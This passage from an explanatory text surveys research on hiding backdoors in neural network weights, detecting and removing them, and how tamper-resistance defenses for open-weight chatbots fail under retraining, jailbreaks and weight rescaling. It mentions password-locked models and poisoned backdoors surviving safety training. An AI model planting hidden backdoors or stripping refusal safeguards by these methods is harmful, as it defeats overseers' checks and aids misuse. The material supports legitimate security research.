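Spence and colleagues write that no protection on the attacker's machine can keep code secret forever, because the processor must eventually receive it in decrypted form. They aim to make each observation require a lot of effort and to ensure that it doesn't help the attacker with the next version of the program.

For some products that is enough. *Breaking State-of-the-Art Binary Code Obfuscation* (Blazytko and Contag, 2018) quotes a developer of the 2007 game *BioShock*: "We were uncracked for 13 whole days." If a game sells mostly in its first weeks, the extra sales from 13 days without pirated copies can pay for a good deal of obfuscation. A vendor can also obfuscate every release differently, so that attackers have to start again each time. And when the protected code runs only once at startup, as in the VLC example, customers hardly notice the slowdown.

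Small extra costs also add up for anyone who has to analyze many programs. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. If each one needed an analysis like theirs, the difference between $13 and $19 would exceed $4 million a day. Obfuscation is therefore useful to malware writers even when any single sample is cheap to analyze, whereas someone who wants to crack one popular program pays the extra six dollars only once.

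Mandel, Choksi and colleagues argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) that the law has long relied on this kind of delay. It generally allows people to take products apart and study them, partly because the work used to be so slow that the inventor kept a head start. A community of enthusiasts needed nearly two years to reconstruct the source code of the game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. In 2026 a single developer with many AI agents reconstructed 99% of the functions in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in about three months. The two games differ in many ways, so this is only a rough measure of the speedup.

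Refusals by AI models don't restore much of the delay. Mandel and colleagues describe a man who wanted to remove Amazon's software from his Amazon tablet. When Claude stopped helping, he switched to Chinese models with downloadable weights and finished the job. One of them was Kimi K3, which had matched the best human analysts in the study by Doria and colleagues.

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) suggests that vendors could also use AI agents to rewrite a whole program differently for each copy, which older obfuscators did only in limited ways. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) deals with protecting code against language models that look for security flaws in it. Spence and colleagues tried simply placing notices in the program asking AI agents not to analyze it. Capable agents immediately recognized that the notices did nothing, and in one setup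 the notices helped them find the protected code.

The value of a delay depends on how long the secret has to last. The protection ends for everybody as soon as one attacker publishes a cracked copy or a key. A game publisher may have earned most of the game's revenue by then. A delay of 13 days does little for a company that has put the same decryption key in every copy of a program and needs it to stay secret for ten years.

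## A backdoor hidden in neural network weights

A neural network is hard to understand even without obfuscation, because a training algorithm, not a programmer, sets its weights, which can number in the billions. Someone who trains a model for a customer could therefore try to hide a backdoor in it, even though the customer receives every weight. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, the customer can't find such a backdoor. These kinds are unusual, though, and the customer may still be able to remove the backdoor without finding it.

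### A loan model from an untrusted supplier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on old applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key it can use to work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests won't reveal the backdoor, because applications altered in the right way almost never occur by chance.

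Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. Backdoor replaces the honest training algorithm, Train, and returns a model and a key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector A, there is a negligible function α such that

| Pr[A(model from Train) = 1] − Pr[A(model from Backdoor) = 1] | ≤ α(n),

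where n is a security parameter, much like the length of a key. A *black-box undetectable* backdoor meets this condition for all efficient detectors that can only query the model. A *white-box undetectable* backdoor meets it even for efficient detectors that receive the complete description of the model, including its architecture and all its weights.

Both definitions compare the supplier's model with the output of a particular honest training algorithm. A backdoored model that is indistinguishable from the models one algorithm produces may be distinguishable from those another produces.

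### A signature check beside the network

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that any model can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. Like the photo editor's signed licenses, their construction uses digital signatures, and the supplier keeps the signing key. An extra component reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer, and otherwise the model answers as usual.

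Finding an input on which this model differs from the original requires forging a signature, which is infeasible even for someone who has all the weights. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many altered loan applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one, because old signatures don't help forge new ones.

The bank can still tell that the network has a backdoor by inspecting it, because the signature checker is a visible addition. The bank is then in a position like that of the analysts who found Gauss's locked payload but couldn't open it. With certain signature schemes, the checker fits into four layers, so it need not make a deep network any deeper. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues couldn't prove that the checker would pass for a product of ordinary training.

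"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also discusses hiding the signature checker with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but concludes that iO is too weak because its guarantee covers only programs with identical outputs. A backdoored model's outputs differ from the clean model's on signed inputs. An obfuscated network would also look nothing like one that came straight from training.

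### Tampering with the random numbers

For a backdoor that survives inspection of the weights, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turned to a simple kind of network, known as *random Fourier features*. It has one hidden layer and computes

h(x) = sign( w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)) ).

The training algorithm picks the vectors g and the shifts b at random and leaves them alone. It adjusts only the weights w.

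In the backdoored version, the vectors g come from a slightly different distribution, which depends on a secret vector k. For every g, the product g·k is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, as 3.5 is. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. Suppose three terms contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for an application. Their sum is 0.4, so the model approves it. Adding k changes the terms to about −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, so the model rejects it.

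Anyone who knows k can recognize the vectors by checking the products g·k. The backdoor relies on the assumption that nobody else can tell them from ordinary random vectors. Telling them apart without k is at least as hard as certain problems about arbitrary lattices, so the attacks on structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 don't refute this assumption. If it holds, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to a bank that also has the training data. The supplier trains the model honestly on the agreed data and cheats only when generating the random numbers.

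The bank can therefore defend itself by supplying the random numbers and demanding a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that such a proof takes much more work than the training does, and that the method suits a supplier who provides only computing power. It is harder to apply when the bank also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training.

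The backdoor has two other weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key k, then use it on any application. The key may also give its holder little advantage. Ordinary networks have *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. The supplier therefore has no exclusive service to sell, even though the bank can't detect the backdoor.

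### Networks that are obfuscated anyway

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, changed the honest algorithm instead. They first showed that if iO exists for circuits, it also exists for neural networks, because a developer can convert a trained network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. They suggest that a developer might do this to every model before release, to protect trade secrets and any personal data that the weights might reveal.

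Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if all honest models go through this process, and if iO and one-way functions exist, a supplier can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever training method was used before the obfuscation.

The license-key lock that hid the photo editor's export code from users who hadn't paid for it can also hide a backdoor from a model's owner. Suppose the backdoor opens only for an input containing a secret string that a pseudorandom generator maps to a value stored in the network. By the same argument as before, nobody without the string can distinguish the obfuscated network from an obfuscated clean one padded to the same size.

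As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, this theorem requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits written as neural networks. No developer releases models like that, because nobody can yet run iO on a program of useful size. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A bank could also refuse to buy an obfuscated network, which would stand out among ordinary trained models whether or not it had a backdoor.

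Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the attack to language models. A supplier can hide a signal in the last digits of a number in a loan application, but a sentence has no such digits. The researchers therefore use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, and they assume that a suitable method exists.

### A backdoor that exists in honest models too

Bogdanov and colleagues returned to unobfuscated networks in July 2026, this time with any number of layers. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

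- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A, which training never changes. The matrix turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, and its entries follow a normal distribution.
- In the remaining layers, a small change in what goes in causes only a small change in what comes out, and a large change causes a large one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

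The supplier's key is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, that A maps to almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore changes the input a good deal but hardly changes the model's output. The supplier could use this to get a forbidden image past a filter that compares images. In the loan backdoor, by contrast, a tiny change to the input reverses the answer.

A random matrix of this shape almost certainly has such vectors because there are 2^n candidates, so honest models contain the same weakness. Finding one of these vectors is believed to be infeasible, but the supplier of a backdoored model knows one because they choose z and A together.

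Inspecting the weights is therefore of little use. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones with an advantage greater than √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even for tests with unlimited computing power, so the backdoor would remain hidden even if P equaled NP or every lattice problem were easy. The earlier constructions hid the backdoor only from efficient detectors, and only under unproven assumptions.

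The key's value still depends on the assumption that standard lattice problems are hard. Anyone with unlimited computing power could find z by trying all 2^n vectors, but under this assumption nobody without the key can efficiently produce two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as the supplier's. The supplier's advantage is a factor of roughly 2^(n/m), reduced by much smaller factors for the network's size and by the distortion in its later layers.

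The backdoor isn't perfectly hidden, because it slightly lowers the sum of the squared entries of A. An honest row has n standard normal entries, whose squares add up to n on average. Requiring the row to cancel z uses up one degree of freedom, which lowers that average to about n − 1. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, the sum over the whole matrix is about a billion, and the backdoor lowers it by about 1,000. But the sum varies by about 45,000 from one honest matrix to the next, so an auditor would need to examine several thousand independently trained models from the same supplier to notice. The test's advantage shrinks as n/m grows, but too slowly to be negligible, so the backdoor doesn't meet the strict 2022 definition.

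For small networks the theorem guarantees much less. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reached at most 84%, so a network that meets the three conditions can be useful. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem does not rule out a rather good detector. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for such sizes to future work.

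They also tested how hard it is to find a vector as good as z, using matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The matrices shrank z to a length of at most 3.3 × 10^−10. They shrank the best vector found by three search methods without access to z only to a length between 0.03 and 0.13. However, z was more extreme here than the theorem allows. A detector with unlimited computing power could recognize such matrices, although perhaps no efficient one could.

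Other researchers have studied backdoors in the kinds of image classifiers people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that detecting their backdoor is as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy variables. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights, so a supplier would need an innocent reason for adding noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, build their backdoor from directions that a modern network has already learned. They only conjecture that it is undetectable in practice.

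### Backdoors that enter through training data

Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data. An attacker adds examples in which triggers, inputs with some secret property, lead to a response the attacker chose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such a backdoor can't have the protection that a signature key gives.

Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels on the examples. If the backdoor works on new triggers, the training algorithm has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same algorithm. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor won't work on new triggers.

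Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. Kaneko also tested three published attacks on ordinary text. Each attacker used 10,000 triggers, and guessing would be right half the time.

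| Secret rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the models memorized examples without learning the rule. They got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

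The defender needs labeled triggers, but a bank that has never seen one may not know there is anything to reconstruct. Kaneko tried to get around this with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight words, the tool's examples were good enough, though the defender often needed more of them than of correctly labeled examples. With ten words, most attempts failed.

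The cryptographic backdoors avoid Kaneko's theorem because their secrets enter through the random numbers or directly through the weights, not through labels. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor might still detect when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function from a known class and makes a backdoored version that differs from it on very few inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender has to tell whether a given input is the trigger.

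If the class is learnable, the defender can win. Suppose a backdoored program for the insurer's premium formula gives the wrong premium to one customer in a million. The defender runs the program on three random customers and works out the formula from the answers, with only a three-in-a-million chance that one of the three is affected. The defender then compares the program's premium for each new customer with the formula's, and a large difference reveals the trigger.

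Christiano and colleagues prove that for a defender with unlimited computing power, defense is exactly as hard as learning. For efficient defenders, defense is strictly easier than learning, so they can protect some classes of functions that they can't learn. But they can't protect classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues use iO to show that no efficient defender can protect all circuits of polynomial size.

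Neural networks can compute anything that circuits can, so no efficient defense works for every network. Like the 2001 theorem, this is a worst-case result, because the attacker in the game may choose any function in the class, including an obfuscated one. Kaneko notes that an attacker who can only poison labels never has this choice, so obfuscation doesn't protect them in this way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

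In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare methods that remove any backdoor a model may have, without trying to detect it, to washing hands without first checking for germs. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir.

The idea goes back to 1980s research on unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, we pick a random number, say 40, and run the program on 27 + 40 and 58 − 40. It returns 67 and 18. We then use it to add those, which gives 85. Each attempt relies on three answers, so it fails at most 45% of the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, we almost certainly get the right sum, even if the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong.

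Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a quantity. Suppose the true premium is 200 + 4a + 150c, as before, but a backdoored model charges a favored customer with a = 10 and c = 2 only 50 dollars. The defender never queries the model about that customer, but about two others on a straight line with them. The model gives premiums of 208 for a = 2 and c = 0, and 374 for a = 6 and c = 1. The premium rises by 166 between these two, and the favored customer is one equal step further along the line, so they should pay 374 + 166 = 540. The defender repeats this with other randomly chosen pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

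The points are chosen so that each one alone looks like a random ordinary input. The model must be accurate on nearly all such inputs, or the bank would have rejected it after testing. An older defense, *randomized smoothing*, averages the model's answers over inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs, which hardly affects its overall accuracy.

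The method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, n. But the two points are usually far from the customer in question, so small errors grow. To guarantee a result within some margin, the model's usual error must be about 20n times smaller than that margin. With 100 inputs, guaranteeing a result within 20 dollars requires a model that is usually accurate to within one cent. A refined version reduces this growth in error if the noise in the true data is harmless.

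Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how a defender can rebuild an entire clean model for some yes-or-no questions. This works when the true answer is close to a combination of parities, each with a substantial weight, as it is for a shallow decision tree. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds those parities by querying the suspicious model, and a backdoor that affects few inputs can't prevent it from finding any of them. The defender then estimates the weights from their own data.

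These guarantees hold regardless of the supplier, but only if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is close to linear, polynomial or a combination of strong parities, and the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that recognizing images or answering questions in English has such a structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for practical models.

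### Undetectable and unremovable

A customer who distrusts a model can also train it further and hope that this destroys any backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that it may not. They convert any network into one that contains three copies of the original and outputs the majority answer. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's errors. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority stays the same and gradient descent leaves every weight as it was. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor resist further training even without the copies, because the checker rejects every training input and so never affects the errors.

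This protects the backdoor only from further training. A customer who holds the weights can still delete two of the three copies and train the one that remains, or cut out the signature checker. A network that doesn't respond to any training would also arouse suspicion. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the random-feature backdoor, which the customer can't detect, could be made to survive further training.

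Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use a signature checker as a watermark so an owner can recognize a stolen model. Further training doesn't weaken the watermark, because the checker is separate from the trained weights. But they acknowledge that it doesn't survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

The security of the signature scheme guarantees that distillation removes the backdoor. Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. Every answer the customer collects is therefore one the clean model would have given, and the new model learns only from these answers. Distillation takes computing time and may reduce accuracy somewhat, but the customer doesn't need to know whether there was a backdoor.

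Bogdanov and colleagues likewise suggest using their secret vector as proof of who trained a model. The owner reveals z, and anyone can confirm with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Their theorem shows that nobody else can feasibly produce such a vector. The mark also doesn't noticeably change how the model behaves, unlike the trained-in fingerprints whose unusual confidence let thieves find them. However, the theorem doesn't rule out erasing the proof, which a thief could do by replacing the first layer with a new random matrix and retraining the rest.

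Kaneko cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which some backdoors that models learned from poisoned data survived safety training. The experiments tested particular training methods on particular models, and no theorem extends the result to other methods that someone holding the weights could choose.

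## A refusal rule in downloadable model weights

Companies that publish chatbots usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Unlike a backdoor, which its supplier hopes the customer never discovers, these refusals are visible to users, and some users want to get past them. On its own servers, a company can also filter requests, monitor customers and close accounts. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of these measures works once the weights are public, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

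### The photo-editor argument applied to a chatbot

The vendor of the photo editor blocked the export command at the interface and obfuscated the whole program, which made it as safe as a program without the export code. A chatbot that refuses forbidden requests is also a full program with a block at the interface. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would work for neural networks if it works for circuits, so the developer could in principle obfuscate the chatbot too.

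The argument uses an imaginary *stripped* model, which is the same size as the refusing model and gives the same output on every input, including the refusals, but lacks the ability to answer the forbidden requests. iO makes the obfuscated versions of the two models impossible to tell apart efficiently. Anyone with the stripped model could obfuscate it, so someone with the obfuscated refusing model can do no more than someone with the stripped model, up to a negligible difference.

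As with the photo editor, this covers every efficient attack. Any correct answers an attacker gets to forbidden questions must come from what the attacker already knew or could learn or build with the permitted outputs.

However, this works only if a stripped model can exist. That was easy to believe for the photo editor, because export code is a separate part of the program. It is much harder to believe for some refusals, because a model that writes persuasive business letters already has most of the abilities needed to write fraudulent ones. If every model of that size that writes good business letters can easily be turned to fraud, iO provides no useful guarantee about fraud.

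The developer must also decide what counts as an output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step draws one word at random. If the released program shows these probabilities, the stripped model must reproduce all of them, including the small probability that the refusing model would comply.

### Forbidden answers among the outputs

The argument works only if the model refuses every prompt that seeks a forbidden answer, just as the photo editor's developer had to block every keyboard shortcut. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that safety training breaks down under *jailbreaks*, prompts worded to get around it. If a prompt draws out a forbidden answer, that answer is one of the model's outputs, so a stripped model can't match it, and an obfuscator can't hide it because it must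 preserve the model's outputs.

With current models, the developer can't realistically expect such prompts to be as hard to find as the key to the locked photo editor. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) observe in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that people regularly discover new jailbreaks.

Even if the obfuscated model refused every forbidden request, the holder might be able to copy it by running it on millions of permitted requests and training an ordinary network on the answers. The copy would be approximate, but the holder could retrain it freely. This doesn't violate the guarantee, since the holder could have made the same copy from the stripped model. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to teach a stripped model the forbidden subject. If that is easy, obfuscation adds little more than the work of making the copy.

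Obfuscation would also remove much of the reason for publishing weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) mention in *Deep Ignorance* that organizations routinely retrain models on their own data. No one knows how to retrain an obfuscated circuit, and researchers couldn't study how the model works.

All this is hypothetical because obfuscating a model would take far too much computation. In 2026, researchers were still trying to obfuscate programs with a few dozen input bits, whereas a typical chatbot performs billions of multiplications for each word.

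### What ordinary weights give away

Developers publish unobfuscated weights, so even the weak guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't apply. Two unobfuscated models with identical outputs can differ greatly in what their holders can do with them.

For example, suppose a model multiplies its input x by two numbers, a and b. It gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so a small training step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 in the first version and 100.01 in the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast.

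*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in BERT-Tiny, a small language model from which the researchers had tried to erase an ability. In one run, restoring the ability took 280 training steps, but it took 25 after they rescaled the weights in a way that left every output unchanged. Counting training steps is an efficient test that distinguishes two models with the same outputs, and iO would rule out any such test.

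Modest retraining is enough to remove the refusals from ordinary open-weight models, as Tamirisa and colleagues and many others report.

To study withheld abilities under controlled conditions, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One seven-billion-parameter model wrote good programs when given the password, but otherwise wrote programs like those of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to restore the full ability through further training without the password.

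For programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Without good solutions to train on, the researchers still often succeeded by marking the model's attempts as right or wrong, but this failed when the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward.

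The weights of these models contain the ability in usable form, so an attacker never needs the password. The password doesn't encrypt anything, unlike the one in Lynn and colleagues' construction.

These locks might have been weak because Greenblatt and colleagues added them to finished models. To check this, they trained small networks of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Removing a lock that had been part of the training from the start took two to four times as many examples, but the total was still small. However, the experiments were meant to show whether auditors can uncover hidden abilities, and the researchers did not try to design locks that resist retraining.

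### Training a model to withstand retraining

TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, tries to make a model resist an attacker's retraining by simulating attacks during training. In each round, it retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would and tests the copy on the forbidden subject. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Another part of the training keeps the model's performance on permitted subjects from falling.

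When TAR aimed for wrong answers after the simulated attack, the model disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, which then quickly recovered. The whole simulated attack eventually failed when TAR instead aimed for maximum uncertainty among the possible answers.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker limited to perhaps 500 training steps. An attacker with a significant fraction of the original training budget could train an unrestricted model instead, and no protection in the weights can prevent that. In tests with up to 26 attacks, the protected models withstood hundreds of training steps, far more than models with any of 12 earlier safeguards.

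Qi and colleagues then tested TAR, whose claimed resistance had by then grown to 5,000 steps, and an earlier method called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions toward random noise. They repeated the original attack on RepNoise with the same code and settings but shuffled the training examples. At two of the settings, the most successful of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. TAR also failed in some runs when they changed only the random choices. Small changes to the training software or to the wording of the test questions also changed the results greatly.

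An attacker can try many times and keep the best result, so a defense that works on average may offer little security. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state precisely which attacks a safeguard resists, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Newer defenses haven't done much better. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the re-testing from two defenses to six and describes how they weaken as the attacker continues training. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing models under nine kinds of attack, cites the observation that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers find that they resist only several hundred.

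Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found even less protection. They tested nine defenses that developers add to a finished model, including TAR and RepNoise, on a model with eight billion parameters. The test was a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for weapons knowledge. At the fastest setting, the unprotected model reached 60% accuracy after 10 training steps, and the protected models took 20 to 66, with TAR lasting the longest. The defenses made the attack two to seven times longer, but it was very short without them.

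Several of these methods are supposed to make a model *unlearn* a subject. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has turned out to "obfuscate hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". This is obfuscation only in the everyday sense, with no proof that the knowledge is hard to recover.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defense meant to work after an attacker has removed a model's refusals. The developer trains the model so that its answers to dangerous requests then contain fatal flaws. The defense passed the tests on seven of eight models, and 51% to 90% of the answers from those seven were fatally flawed. The defense did not cause all of these flaws, since one of the models already made such errors 45% of the time without it.

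An attacker who holds the weights can also ask the same question repeatedly, then compare and combine the answers. This produced complete, usable procedures for 8% of the requests with one model and 62.5% with another. A server could limit the number of attempts, but an attacker running downloaded weights faces no such limit.

### Leaving the ability out

A model with any of these defenses once had the ability and may still have it. The defenses correspond to blocking the export command at the interface. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others (2023), who describe the usual effect of such late training as a thin "wrapper" over almost unchanged capabilities.

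Removing the export code corresponds to never teaching the model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data, which produced a real example of the stripped model that is hypothetical in the obfuscation argument. The filtered model's outputs don't exactly match those of a refusing model, but attacks on it give a rough idea of what attackers could still do with a perfectly obfuscated refusing model.

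The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version added a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained keywords. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

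O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defenses added after training. Harmless retraining had no effect on the filtered models, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid *circuit breaking*, a defense that scrambles the model's internal response to harmful text.

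Ten thousand steps is still a small attack. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200. Each step costs more with a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

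Filtering has drawbacks similar to those Garg and colleagues saw in removing features from software, which takes a long time and may leave the developer unsure what can stay. A model's developer has to choose the forbidden subjects before the most expensive part of training, and filtering also removes harmless text. In the final stage, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the keyword list would have removed.

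A user can also give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question, since they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text. Software doesn't have this weakness, since a photo editor whose export code has been removed can't export pictures even if a user gives it a manual on file formats.

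In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the result itself, using the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They trained the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one for 293 steps on questions from the biology test. They then repeated the training after rescaling the weights, again without changing any outputs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
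|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly, but rescaling let it catch up on the training questions. Rescaling a model trained on unfiltered data made it look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of how the weights are written down.

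That conclusion seems too strong. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered model. The comparison also uses a faster scaling only for the filtered model, although an attacker could try to speed up the unfiltered one. The figures are averages of three runs that varied by several points. Training for 293 steps on test questions is also a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

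The experiment shows that a count of training steps means little unless the testers have looked for the version of the weights that learns fastest. An attacker can rescale the weights with little compute and no extra data. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering may still be useful, and in the February tests the filtered model lasted 126 steps, longer than the nine other defenses.

### Limits on what anyone can prove

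A model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly, so a developer can't prove that learning will be slow just by showing that the information is absent. Rosati and colleagues show this with a tiny example. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model computes a·x. The developer releases the model untrained, with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. One step of gradient descent, with step size 1, changes a to 1, after which every answer is right.

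The model contained no information about the answer, but its structure already suited the task. A filtered language model may be similar, because it has learned general biology and how to read scientific papers. A proof of resistance would have to limit how much progress training can make at each step, for every equivalent version of the weights that the attacker can reach. The obfuscation argument doesn't provide such a limit either. It shows that the refusing model is as safe as the stripped one, but not how safe the stripped one is.

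Another approach is to make training slow. SpecDef, a method Rosati and colleagues presented in a February paper, does this without changing the model's outputs. Gradient descent has to take small steps wherever the model's error curves sharply, or training breaks down. SpecDef multiplies some of a layer's effects by a large factor, such as 10,000, and adds another layer that shrinks them back. The error then curves so sharply that ordinary steps wreck the model and safe steps are too small to have any effect.

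In tests on language models with eight and twenty billion parameters, training failed whenever the factor was large enough. But SpecDef prevents retraining on any subject, so it blocks legitimate users as well as attackers. A hospital could not adapt the model to its own records, much as it could not adapt an obfuscated model.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. Multiplying by 1,000,000 is the same as multiplying by 100 three times, and training copes much better with several moderate factors than with one huge one. An attacker who makes the model about k times larger can reduce the largest factor from M to M^(1/k). If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double k to bring the largest factor back to the same size. In an experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest version took about ten times as many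 parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The theorem applies to more than SpecDef. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, Rosati and colleagues show that a defender must put large factors in the weights to make the error surface curve arbitrarily sharply without changing the outputs. They conclude that slowing training can't provide security against a capable attacker. It can still prevent people from removing safeguards by accident. The result doesn't rule out defenses that work differently, and Rosati and colleagues name cryptography and special hardware as possibilities.

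### Models that need the owner's permission

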